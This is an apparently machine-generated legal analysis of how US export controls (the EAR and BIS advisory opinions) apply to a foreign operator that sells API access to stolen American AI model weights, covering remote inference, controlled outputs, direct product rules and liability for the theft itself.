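# Stolen Model Weights, Remote Inference and Export Controls

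## The case and the rules it falls under

United States export controls restrict what may leave the country, where it may go and who may have it. They were developed for things that are sent from one place to another, such as machine tools, computer chips, software and engineering drawings. An AI company can now sell the use of a model to customers abroad without sending them the model, and so can anyone who steals a copy. Whether a foreign business that sells access to a stolen American model breaks American export law depends on which of its acts one examines and on a few definitions, which need to be set out first.

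A current AI model consists of a design and its weights, the billions of numbers tuned in training. The weights are stored in a large file that can be copied like any other, and anyone who has the file, knows the design and has enough suitable chips can run the model about as well as its developer can. Developers of closed models therefore guard the file and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The customer's program sends a query over the network, and the developer's servers run the model and return text, code or an image, but not the weights. Running a model on one machine to answer queries from another is called remote inference.

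The large American developers typically keep their servers in the United States. The policy scholar Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border when foreign customers use their models as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". When a thief runs a stolen copy of a model abroad, the weights and servers are outside the United States, but the customer still receives only the model's answers.

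API access is different from renting chips, though people sometimes confuse the two. A company that rents chips in someone else's data center runs its own software and data on them. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives "remote access" roughly this meaning: the use of computing power in another company's data center, with no hardware, software or technology delivered to the user. An API customer sends queries to a model that someone else has chosen, loaded and kept running.

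### Items, and the acts that move them

Several federal agencies run export controls. The State Department handles weapons, the Treasury handles sanctions, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission split nuclear matters. Most other goods, whether civilian or "dual-use" (with both civilian and military uses), fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

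The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit agency, the act lets the President regulate exports of technologies and other items, along with certain high-risk activities of US persons. It directs the President to do so primarily through Commerce, and authorizes Commerce to keep a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and to require licenses for them.

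Nearly everything in the EAR depends on the definition of "item". BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the regulations, defines an item as a commodity, software or technology. Software is a collection of one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Technology is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item, and it can take any form, from a blueprint to a conversation. A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology.

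A chip is plainly a commodity, but weights are harder to classify. They are not a program in the everyday sense, though the program that runs a model is useless without them, and an engineer could not read them like a manual. The only list entry BIS has written for weights, ECCN 4E091, put them in the technology group, marked by the "E" in the number. BIS created the entry in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026.

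The definition does not include services, and for that reason BIS long told cloud companies that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR. Congress wrote the same three kinds of item into ECRA itself (text on FindLaw), so BIS could not add services by regulation alone.

The rules apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR." BIS's *Part 734* gives that status to everything inside the United States and to all items of US origin, wherever they are. The definition does not depend on who owns the item or how the holder got it. Foreign-made items are also subject to the EAR if they contain more than a set share of controlled American content. That share is usually 25 percent of the value, but it is 10 percent for a few heavily restricted destinations and zero for certain sensitive goods. Foreign-made items are covered too if they are the "direct product" of specified American technology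 or software, or are made in a plant built on it. This is how a chip from a factory in Asia can fall under American rules.

Published information and software are not subject to the EAR, and neither are the results of fundamental research. A closed model is therefore a different case from one whose developer has posted the weights for anyone to download.

BIS warns readers not to confuse "subject to the EAR" with a license requirement. The phrase means only that the agency has jurisdiction. Within that jurisdiction, the EAR control a short set of acts.

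An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, including by email. A reexport occurs when someone sends an item that is subject to the EAR between two foreign countries. An item that only passes through a country in transit is treated as going to its final destination. A transfer within a country is a change in the end user or end use of an item inside the same foreign country. For example, a firm in Kuala Lumpur makes a transfer if it hands its server to the firm next door, or if it keeps the server but puts it to a different use.

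Release has no counterpart in ordinary shipping. A person releases technology or source code by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or by passing it on in speech or writing. Foreign persons are individuals who are not US citizens, permanent residents or members of a protected group such as refugees, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a laboratory in California shows controlled source code to a French engineer, it has exported the code to France, even if the code never leaves the building. Likewise, a release in one foreign country to a national of another is a deemed reexport. Deemed exports cover source code, which people write, but not object code, which machines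 execute.

Two further rules matter when someone takes a file over a network. BIS requires authorization for any act that causes a release, to oneself or to another person, to the same extent as for an export or reexport to that person. This expressly includes using "access information", such as passwords, network access codes and decryption keys. However, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in a Country Group D:5 country. Countries in that group, including China, are under US arms embargo.

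### How a license requirement arises

Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may carry out a transaction subject to the EAR without a license unless the regulations affirmatively require one. A license is BIS's authorization for an export, reexport or other regulated activity. BIS describes the share of exports and reexports that need a license application as "relatively small". License Exceptions are standing authorizations in the regulations for transactions that would otherwise need a license and that meet stated conditions.

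Many license requirements start from the list. The exporter finds the entry that describes the item. Each entry has a classification number, or ECCN, and lists one or more reasons for control. The exporter then checks a table called the Country Chart for a mark where the destination's row meets the column for each reason. BIS's *Part 732*, a step-by-step guide to the regulations, uses entry 6A007 as its example. BIS controls the items in that entry for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons, so the exporter checks all three columns, and a mark in any of them means that the shipment needs a license or an exception. The same instrument may therefore need a license for one country and not for another.

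An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry on the list is EAR99. BIS calls this class a "basket", and it includes most ordinary goods. The Country Chart does not apply to EAR99 items, but they can still need a license under rules that don't depend on the list. Many exporters wrongly take the label to mean "uncontrolled".

Those requirements depend on the destination, the people involved or what they will do with the item. The broadest is an embargo. Part 732 lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria as countries under a comprehensive embargo, and an export there generally needs authorization whatever the item is. China is not on that list. It is in Country Group D:5, which triggers many narrower requirements but does not by itself mean that every American product needs a license to go there. Separate rules restrict dealings that involve particular end users, such as people whose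 export privileges BIS has taken away, or particular end uses. License Exceptions seldom remove any of these requirements.

Two further prohibitions concern conduct more than shipping. US persons (citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States) may not support certain weapons programs or certain foreign military-intelligence bodies without a license. This ban does cover services, even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. General Prohibition Ten, in Part 736, applies to anyone who deals with an item subject to the EAR while knowing that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. BIS's list of covered dealings includes selling, buying, financing, storing, using, transporting and servicing.

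Under these rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS infers this awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. A buyer who suspects wrongdoing and deliberately avoids asking about it may have knowledge in the legal sense.

### The worked case

Intruders break into the network of a US laboratory and copy the weights of a closed model, which the laboratory offers only through its API. The copy goes to a company (the operator) that is incorporated in a third country and has no American parent. The operator loads the weights onto American AI chips in its own data center, sets up an API and sells access more cheaply than the laboratory does, having paid nothing to train the model. Its customers are in the host country, China, the United States and other countries.

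An operator with American chips, Chinese customers and a host government on fair terms with Washington would be an ordinary business in Southeast Asia if its model had not been stolen. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the top ten importers of advanced chips in the early 2020s, as BIS tightened the rules on selling them to China. Data centers in the region then rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the hardware. When BIS (2026) announced its November 2026 rule on the subject, it referred to "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

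The host country is under no US embargo and is not in Country Group D:5, but the analysis of the chips may also depend on whether it is Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Since November 19, 2026, advanced computing items have needed a license for those five countries, with an exclusion for qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

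The case breaks down into five acts.

1. Copying the weights out. The intruders transmit the file from the laboratory's servers in the United States to a machine abroad, from which it reaches the operator. The laboratory has not agreed to any of this and may not know of it for months.
2. Storing and running the weights. The operator keeps the file in its data center and loads it onto the chips. Everything in this act happens inside the host country.
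3. Sending a second copy to another country. The operator passes the file to a partner, a buyer or a second data center of its own, and the weights themselves cross a border again, this time between two foreign countries.
4. Receiving a query and returning an answer. The weights stay where they are. A question comes in over the network, and text or code goes back to a customer in one of the four places.
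5. Supplying the operator. Others sell it chips, rent it space and power, or help its engineers to get the model running. These suppliers may be American or foreign, and may or may not know what the data center is for.

Each act has to be analyzed separately because the facts that determine whether it needs a license differ. The file moves in the first and third acts but not in the second and fourth. In the fifth, the thing supplied may be a commodity, technology or a service, depending on the supplier. The person who has to comply also differs, and may be an intruder, the operator, or a chip distributor who does not know of the laboratory. Even if the operator's copy is contraband, the answers drawn from it are not all illegal exports for that reason alone, and the people who moved the file could still have broken the rules even if the answers are lawful. An act that complies with the EAR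 can also break other laws. Breaking into the laboratory's network is a crime under other American laws, whether or not it violates the EAR.

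## Why answering a query is not an export of the model

A customer in China types a question. The operator's servers in the host country run the stolen model on it, and a few paragraphs of text go back to China. On the reading of the EAR that BIS has published since 2009, the operator has not sent the model to China. The argument has three premises:

1. The EAR control the movement of items.
2. An export or reexport requires somebody to send the item or to reveal it.
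3. A customer who queries a model gets an answer, and gets neither the weights nor a view of them.

If all three hold, answering the query does not export or reexport the model. This conclusion applies only to the model, since the answer may itself contain controlled information.

OpenAI has made the same argument about its own API. In *Inquiry Regarding Export Classification (ECCN / EAR99) for OpenAI API*, Pham posted the company's reply to a question about how to classify the product. OpenAI wrote that it gives customers no copy of its models or weights, and that providing a service is neither an export nor a reexport. BIS's own texts are better evidence, because a support desk's email carries little legal weight and OpenAI has an interest in the answer.

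### Items and services

BIS has confirmed that it meant to leave services out of the definition of an item. In the preamble to *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the agency told two commenters who had asked about services that the EAR do not control services "as such", apart from the rule on Americans who help certain weapons programs and General Prohibition Ten. Outside those two provisions, exporters do not have to analyze a service separately. The State Department's arms rules do control some services, and the two departments published their revised definitions together, so BIS was aware of that alternative.

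BIS added, however, that it regulates the movement of commodities, software and technology whether or not the movement is part of a service. A repair company that ships a controlled spare part abroad cannot avoid a license by billing for labor. For an API, the question is therefore whether the customer receives any item along with the service.

BIS had already answered this question for cloud computing. In October 2008, a company asked BIS about renting out computing capacity over the internet. Customers stored data or ran programs on the company's machines, and the company could not see which programs they ran. BIS (2009) replied in January that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

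The company also asked whether it had to find out its customers' nationality. BIS said no, because the service was not subject to the EAR. That answer did not rely on the company's inability to see what its customers were doing, so it should also hold for an AI operator, which can read every query. A provider's knowledge does matter under the weapons provision. BIS advised that a provider who knows that a user will be involved in certain missile work should consider the user's location. It also warned that the Treasury might require a license for the same service.

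The 2009 opinion shows that BIS has long been able to restrict remote use. License Exception APP allowed exports of certain computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not gain access to them, "either physically or computationally". BIS told the company that this condition would bind a computer exported under the exception even if its owner used it to provide an uncontrolled service, but it excused pooled systems, where nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. The restriction on remote use was a condition of the authorization to export the hardware. The stolen weights left the United States without any authorization, so no such condition applies to them.

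### Using software without receiving it

BIS's 2014 opinion is a closer precedent for API access than its 2009 opinion. The customers in the 2009 opinion ran their own programs on someone else's machines, whereas an API customer uses a program that the provider has chosen and installed.

In September 2014 a company asked BIS whether it needed a license to let foreign government users work with its encryption software, which was on the Commerce Control List, through "cloud-based storefronts". These are online shops whose customers use an application on the seller's server and never download it. BIS found no export of software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). The foreign user sends data to the server, which processes it and sends the result back. BIS therefore saw no basis for requiring a license, even for government users to whom sending a copy might well have required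 one.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* sharply criticized the opinion at the time. It gave the example of a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server. Apart from a slight lag, the person works exactly as if the program were on their own hard drive, yet on BIS's "literalist" view nobody has exported it. This is a fair criticism of the policy, because a government that wants to deny someone the use of a program gains little by denying them only the file.

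It is weaker as an argument that BIS misread its regulations. The EAR list the acts that count as exports, and letting someone benefit from an item is not among them. The list in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* does include one case in which nothing has to move and nobody has to learn anything, but it covers only a person in the United States transferring registration, control or ownership of certain spacecraft to a foreign party. The comparison with Photoshop also fits AI models imperfectly. Unlike an API customer, a person who holds the weights can copy them, keep them permanently, retrain them without limit and remove the safeguards. Even so, in June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite view of access to two Anthropic models.

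In its 2014 opinion, BIS said that "there may be export of technology in this context" but did not explain what technology it meant. It probably meant technical information in the processed data, such as a controlled design returned to an engineer. But BIS later classed advanced weights as technology, in the since-removed entry 4E091, so the 2014 opinion, which is about software, could be read as not covering weights at all. I think that reading is too strict.

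BIS reasoned that only the customer's data and the results travel, and this holds for model weights as well as for code.

### Access that reveals nothing

If weights are technology, releasing them would be enough for an export, even without a shipment. So it matters how much a foreign person has to see for a release to occur.

According to the 2016 preamble, an inspection is a release only if it actually reveals technology or source code, and a brief look at a machine may reveal neither. "Theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because such access by definition reveals nothing. Three commenters wanted BIS to add "actually" or "substantively" to the rule, but BIS declined because it thought the meaning was already clear.

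In 2015 BIS proposed to count it as a release when Americans abroad apply know-how acquired in the United States, but only if doing so reveals technology to foreigners. BIS dropped the clause as unnecessary because the rules on inspection and on oral or written exchanges already covered it. On that logic, a consultant who uses controlled know-how to solve a client's problem, and hands over only the solution, has not released the know-how. An API customer is in the client's position, since the operator applies the weights to the question and the customer sees the result.

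BIS also issued an opinion in January 2011 about a cloud provider whose foreign network administrators might come across controlled files that customers had uploaded. It concluded that the provider was not an exporter and so could not be making a deemed export to its own staff. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, exporter or not, which is why the rule uses the word "deemed". That objection is hard to answer using the opinion's reasoning. The 2016 wording better supports much the same result, at least for administrators who could open a file but do not.

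The 2011 opinion would not help the operator much in any case, because it covers what customers upload, and the engineers who load the stolen weights are handling the operator's own copy. Foreign employees' access to other controlled software or technology remains subject to the EAR, as the lawyer Thomas DeButts noted.

### A terabyte and a few kilobytes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thousand-word answer in English is about 6,000 characters, or 6 kilobytes, so the weights are roughly 170 million times the size of the answer. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the weights would take about 22 hours to send and the answer about half a millisecond.

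The EAR set no minimum size for technology, so even a one-page drawing can be an export. The figures show only that an answer is too small to contain the model. A customer who collected 170 million such answers would have a terabyte of text, which might be enough to train an imitation, but the imitation would have different weights. If someone did work out the original weights from the answers, they would have received the model, and the argument would fail in their case.

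### When the server is abroad

The 2014 opinion deals mostly with a server in the United States, but its last two sentences are the closest official text to the case of a third-country data center. BIS noted that the company could set up a cloud storefront abroad by exporting its encryption software under a license exception to a non-government user anywhere except Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. If government users then worked with the software, "no reexport of the software would take place".

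The 2014 case shares most of its facts with the worked case. American software, still subject to the EAR, was on a foreign company's server, and a user whom the rules treat more strictly than the company used it remotely. BIS found no reexport. The same reasoning leads to the same result when the software is model weights instead of encryption software and the user is a Chinese customer instead of a government. The cases differ in how the software reached the server, since the company in 2014 would have sent it lawfully.

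When the customer is in the host country, nothing crosses a border, so answering a query could only count as a transfer within the country. BIS did not mention transfers in 2014, and it would be odd to call customers the new end users of a file they never hold. But this argument is less certain than it was, because BIS has begun to use the phrase "remote end user" for companies that rent computing power, as WilmerHale notes in its account of the chip rules.

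American customers are the easiest case. BIS confirmed in 2016 that the EAR do not control imports and that sending an item to the United States is not a reexport, so the operator could send the whole file of weights back to California without reexporting it.

### Harder cases

Real services often involve more than questions and answers, and sometimes an item does travel.

An operator might have customers install a small program that sends their queries and displays the results but does not contain the weights. In 2009, BIS treated such programs separately from the service. Sending customers software that is subject to the EAR is an export, but sending them publicly available software is not. A program that the operator wrote in the host country would usually be foreign software, outside the EAR unless it contains enough controlled American code. If the intruders also took the laboratory's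 unpublished client program, sending it to China would be a reexport, which might or might not need a license.

Similar rules apply to manuals. BIS said in 2009 that unpublished manuals, instructions or consulting that teach a customer how to use the service are technology subject to the EAR, and a National Law Review article on cloud services gives the same warning. An API guide that the operator's staff wrote from scratch is a foreign document. The laboratory's internal notes on running the model are American technology, so an operator that emails them to a customer in a third country has reexported them, even if the customer only wanted help with an error message.

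API keys are a harder case. Since December 2024 the EAR have classified "software keys", which allow users to use software or hardware, in the same way as the software or hardware they unlock. If the software needs a license for a destination, so does the key. An API key lets a customer use a model, so the provision, read literally, might cover it. The better reading is that the provision concerns keys for software that the user has received or could receive, such as a license code for an installed program. Otherwise a password for any online application would need the same license as a copy of the application, a result that BIS rejected in a 2014 opinion it has not withdrawn. Even if an API key did follow the weights' classification, it would now carry few license requirements, because the list entry for weights is gone.

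A password to the operator's storage system lets a customer take the model file, whereas an API key only lets them query the model. The EAR require authorization to share such "access information" if the person sharing it knows that it will lead to an unauthorized release. In September 2023, BIS clarified that release here includes object code as well as source code (Todd, Chandler and MacCallum, 2024, *Export Controls Evolving for Infosec Threats to Cloud, SaaS, IaaS, AI Platforms*).

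The argument fails when a customer pays the operator to fine-tune the model (train it further on the customer's data) and then downloads the result. As long as the tuned version stays on the operator's servers, the customer is still only sending queries. Once a customer in another country downloads it, a full set of weights crosses a border, most of it the laboratory's work. The operator might point to the 2009 opinion, in which BIS found that a provider is not the exporter when users export data they produced on its machines. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) read that opinion as making the cloud user generally responsible for compliance. But those users brought their own programs and data, whereas here the operator supplies the weights. BIS later took a stricter view even of ordinary cloud companies, warning in its since-rescinded *AI Diffusion Rule* that a provider who helps a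 foreign customer train a model with controlled weights might be aiding a violation if the customer exported the weights without a license.

Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and produce a small add-on file, which is useless without those weights. A customer who receives only the add-on has not received the model. Whether the add-on contains American technology is an open question, and none of BIS's cloud opinions helps answer it.

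### The limits of the opinions

An advisory opinion answers one request on the facts stated in it. BIS warned at the end of the 2009 opinion that any deviation from those facts might bring different obligations. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the three opinions address the duties of cloud providers more than those of users, and BIS never meant them as a comprehensive set of rules. Under Part 748 of BIS's regulations, nobody may cite an advisory opinion as evidence that another agency lacks jurisdiction.

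They are still in use, though. All three were on BIS's public list, *Advisory Opinions*, in May 2026. Members of Congress have worked from the same understanding of the law. When the Remote Access Security Act came before the Senate, Senator Dave McCormick, one of its sponsors, said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign users reach advanced chips remotely. A sponsor has reason to exaggerate the gap in BIS's authority, but few people would draft a bill to grant a power they thought BIS already had.

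The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips makes the 2009 opinion less secure. WilmerHale calls the rule a significant exception to the opinion, and the National Law Review reports that BIS now considers some sales of computing power to Chinese companies to have been covered since 2023. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), however, the new restrictions apply to exports, reexports and transfers of hardware to data centers. BIS regulated remote access by controlling the movement of the chips, much as it had with License Exception APP. It did not declare that using a chip remotely counts as receiving it, and the rule contains no such claim about models.

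None of the opinions considered stolen software. The customers in 2009 ran their own programs, the administrators in 2011 managed files that customers had uploaded, and the seller in 2014 could use a license exception to put its software on a foreign server. In the 2009 and 2014 opinions, BIS looked at what reached the user, and the customer of a stolen model receives the same kind of thing as the customer of a licensed one. That is a good reason to extend the 2014 conclusion to the operator's answers, but it does not justify the operator's possession of the weights. The operator would need a ground other than the seller's license exception to show that the weights could lawfully be on its server.

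## When the answer itself is controlled technology

In its 2014 opinion on cloud storefronts, BIS found no export of software but left open the possibility of an export of technology. An AI model's answer is the obvious candidate for such an export. The customer never receives the weights but does receive the answer, and if the answer contains technology, the provider has transferred an item to the customer.

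An answer counts as technology under BIS's definition only if it contains information necessary to develop, make, use or maintain an item. The EAR does not cover any other information.

Suppose a customer in Shanghai asks the operator's model to summarize a novel. Nobody needs the summary to make, run or repair anything, so it is not technology, even though the operator generated it with stolen American weights on American chips. If the customer then asks how to manufacture an advanced AI chip of a type on the Commerce Control List, and the model returns a working procedure with temperatures, gas mixtures and etching times, that procedure is production technology. An engineer in Arizona would need a license to email the same unpublished text to Shanghai.

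Most technical answers fall between the two. The list generally controls only "required" technology, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. BIS gives the example of a product that is on the list only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400 or more, so only D and E are required technology. An answer that explains only A, B and C is still technology, but the entry's license requirement does not apply to it.

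Entries for "use" technology are also narrower than they look. BIS defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and exporters generally read this as requiring all six. Under that reading, advice on clearing an error message from a controlled machine would not qualify, because it covers only one or two of them.

A model's wrong answers may fall outside the definition of controlled technology, because a procedure that doesn't work is hardly necessary for producing anything. The operator may have no way to tell which answers are wrong.

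### The argument for controlling outputs

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* (December 2025) argues that export agencies should act. Its main point is that the EAR and the State Department's arms rules both define controlled information by its content. A missile guidance schematic is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a model drew it.

The Law Reform Institute, the group behind the article, also tested models from four leading American developers. With help from a specialist who used to analyze such questions for the State Department, it asked the models straightforward questions about several categories of weapons and did not try to get around their safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data. The institute didn't build anything to check that the answers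 were right, and it tested against the arms rules, not the EAR. The tests are good evidence that models can produce controlled information, but they don't show how often ordinary customers receive it.

Just Security considers the company that develops and runs the model to be the exporter, since that company decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. The operator cannot be an exporter, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. But a foreign company can make a reexport, so the operator could be the reexporter, since it sends the answers.

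In June 2026, after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* between three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any access to the running model. Rozenshtein thought the definition of technology arguably covers outputs that help someone develop or use controlled tools for cyberattacks.

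This theory avoids the question of whether the model was released, because the user plainly receives the output. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order named models, not outputs, and outputs that do not exist yet are at most "potential access", which BIS does not count as a release. Opening an account for a Chinese customer would therefore export nothing, and each answer would have to be judged separately after the model produced it.

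### An answer made abroad

All three articles are about American companies, whose answers easily fall under the EAR. BIS has jurisdiction over a chip procedure as soon as a server in Virginia generates it, and sending it to Shanghai is an export.

The operator generates the answer in the host country. Under BIS's Part 734, the answer is subject to the EAR only if it is of US origin, contains enough controlled American technology, or is the direct product of specified American technology, software or plant. The operator may therefore face fewer controls than the laboratory would on the same answer.

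BIS's glossary does not define "US origin," but the structure of Part 734 suggests that text generated abroad is not American just because the model weights are. Part 734 has separate provisions for foreign items made with American technology, and they would be pointless if using American technology were enough to make the product American. A part that a factory in Penang cuts on an American lathe is Malaysian, and by the same logic, so is text that a data center in Penang generates with American weights.

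The argument is much stronger when the model repeats a passage memorized from its training data, as models sometimes do. If the laboratory trained its model on a client's unpublished process manual and the stolen copy reproduces a page of it, that page is still American technology, and sending it to China is a reexport.

This would matter even if the page matched no entry on the list. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the EAR have for more than 30 years barred both Americans and foreigners from reexporting any US-origin item if they know that doing so would support a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

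The rule on controlled American content, with its usual threshold of 25 percent, covers foreign technology "commingled with or drawn from" American technology. One could argue that every answer is drawn from the weights.

But BIS counts only content that would itself need a license for the destination, under the Commerce Control List or an embargo. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed the entry for weights. Without an entry, the weights are presumably EAR99 and so add nothing to the American share of an answer sent to China. The argument for counting them is stronger for an answer sent to Cuba, where even EAR99 items generally need a license. Even then, the weights stay on the operator's server and are not part of the answer the customer receives.

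The content rule matters more when the answer itself contains listed American technology. A customer might upload an American drawing of a controlled component and have the model improve it. BIS treats a modified design as a new item, but the new drawing would still contain American technology. If the new drawing is worth $100,000 and the controlled American part of it is worth $30,000, the share is 30 percent and the drawing is subject to the EAR. If the American part is worth $20,000, the drawing is below the threshold for most destinations. For some gas turbine engine technology there is no minimum, even if people abroad have only "consulted" it.

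This calculation gives absurd results at API prices. BIS values a foreign product at its market price, which is normally what the buyer pays. If a five-cent answer contains an American process step worth $50,000, the American share comes to 100 million percent. BIS would presumably value the procedure instead of the query. Whatever value BIS uses, anyone who wants to rely on the threshold for technology must first file a report with the agency and give it thirty days to respond. An operator that has not filed cannot use the exclusion, however small the American share, and a company with stolen weights is very unlikely to file.

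### The direct product rules

A direct product is the immediate product, "including processes and services", of using technology or software, a definition BIS repeats in its summary table of the rules. An answer fits this definition almost perfectly, since the model produces the answer directly when the operator runs the weights. The word "services" even seems to bring the service of answering queries under the EAR as well.

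A definition has effect only through the rules that use the term. The direct product rules in Part 734 cover "foreign-produced items", and a service is not an item, so a model's summary of a novel stays outside them. A chip procedure may come under the rules because it contains technology, and the operator cannot avoid this by calling the sale a service. Code that the model writes for a customer is software, so it can come under them too.

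Each rule also specifies which American technology or software must have gone into the product. While model weights had an entry on the control list, some of the rules covered them as an input, at least on paper. For example, the rule for Russia and Belarus applies to listed items made directly with anything in the list's software and technology groups. If listed weights had generated a controlled procedure for a Russian customer, the procedure would have met the rule's terms. Now that the entry is gone, none of the rules specifies a general-purpose model's weights as an input. The weights of a model built for a narrow controlled purpose might still fall under another entry.

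An item can also be covered if the plant that makes it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself the direct product of listed American technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to producing an item. Advanced AI chips are generally direct products of listed American technology wherever they are made, so if a data center counts as a plant, its chips could be the major component that brings the answers under the EAR.

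Two rules would then matter for Chinese customers. The first applies if the seller knows that a party to the transaction is a company with a particular footnote on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties. It covers any foreign-produced item, whether or not the item itself is on a control list. BIS wrote this rule for Huawei. Any answer to Huawei that counted as technology would be subject to the EAR, even if it was about an ordinary product. The second rule covers technology for advanced AI chips when that technology is sent to China, which is what the customer in Shanghai asked for.

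The direct product rule for foreign-made weights, which BIS removed in November along with the list entry, gives this reading some support because it treated advanced chips and computers as the plant or component that produced the weights. But that rule covered weights, not answers, and BIS would hardly have needed it if the general rules already applied to whatever a data center produces. The reading is also too broad. Under it, a drawing that a Malaysian engineer made on a workstation with American-designed chips could become subject to the EAR whenever Huawei received it. An AI chip contributes more to an answer than a workstation does to a drawing, but the text of the rules does not make that distinction. BIS could argue the plant theory, and a court might accept it for the chip procedure, but it is a weak basis for saying that the operator's technical answers are generally subject to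 the EAR.

### Published information, knowledge and volume

Even an answer that meets one of these tests may be exempt as published information, meaning information made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting information on an open website is enough. Models learn largely from public text, so the exemption probably covers most of the technical information they give out.

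Just Security argues that the exclusion for published information does not cover every answer a model gives. A model can combine scattered public facts into a procedure that nobody has published, or go beyond those facts. Just Security also argues that an answer is not published just because anyone may use the model, since the model wrote it for one customer. The second point seems right. The first is harder to apply, because someone would have to decide whether an answer that joins ten published steps contains anything beyond them. If the only new thing is the convenience of having the steps in one place, it is difficult to say what unpublished technology the customer has received.

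An operator can violate ordinary license requirements even if it doesn't know what its model is telling people, because civil liability under the EAR is strict and doesn't require intent. Just Security adds that a developer would not automatically be excused if a customer used a trick to get past the model's safeguards.

Knowledge matters more under the direct product rules, because several apply only if there is "knowledge" of the destination or the customer. No employee reads an answer before it goes out, but an operator that has a contract with Huawei knows who its customer is. The weapons provisions that CSET describes also depend on knowledge, but the operator would need to know what the customer is working on, which a single query may not reveal.

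The number of answers also makes classification difficult. Classifying a piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which customers can misstate. Even at one hour each, checking a million answers would take 500 people a year. According to Just Security, developers can neither classify answers reliably as they are generated nor block every sensitive subject without crippling their models.

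This is a strong argument against requiring a license decision for every answer, but it does not change the legal status of any particular answer. Investigators who obtained the operator's logs could pick out a handful of answers about chip manufacturing or turbine blades and have experts classify them. They would still have to show that each one contained unpublished information and was subject to the EAR despite being generated in the host country.

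## Whether the theft is itself an export violation

Each answer the operator sells is a few kilobytes of text, but the intruders sent the whole weights file abroad. That transmission out of the United States was an export, whether or not the owner consented. The remaining questions are who is responsible for the export and whether it needed a license.

### Who is responsible for the export

Intruders working from abroad instruct the laboratory's server to send them the file, so strictly speaking the server sends it, not the intruders. If the export rules were applied mechanically, the laboratory would have exported its own weights, and the intruders could not be "exporters" because they are abroad.

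The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with this by adding paragraph (b) of *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), which requires whoever causes a release to have authorization for it "to the same extent" as for an export. BIS explained in the preamble that the hacker, not the unwitting victim, is responsible for the theft. It based this on the old principle that a company exporting a machine does not cause the buyer's later reexport of it. By the same principle, a company that puts technology in a database does not cause a stranger to take it out.

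The paragraph covers releases through passwords and similar access information "or otherwise", so it also applies to intruders who exploit a flaw in the laboratory's software. An intruder does not have to know what they are taking. BIS contrasted the paragraph with its rule on handing over passwords, which does require knowledge, and treated the transfer of the file as the release. An intruder who copies an entire disk without realizing that it contains the weights has still caused a release.

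The laboratory can be liable if, to use BIS's examples, it conspires with the thief or stores technology in a database knowing that the thief will take it without a required license. Knowing that hackers would like its weights, as every AI company does, is surely not enough. A laboratory would be in a weaker position if it had found the intruders in its network and left the file within their reach, because knowledge under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly likely to happen.

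The question is simpler for insiders. An employee who uploads the file from California to the operator has made an ordinary export. An employee who sells the intruders a password, knowing what they want it for, is in the same legal position as one who hands over the weights.

Intruders often route a stolen file through rented servers in several countries. A relay in Frankfurt does not make the theft an export to Germany, because the file only passes through. But intruders who keep a copy are recipients too, and whether the release to them needed a license depends on who they are and where they are.

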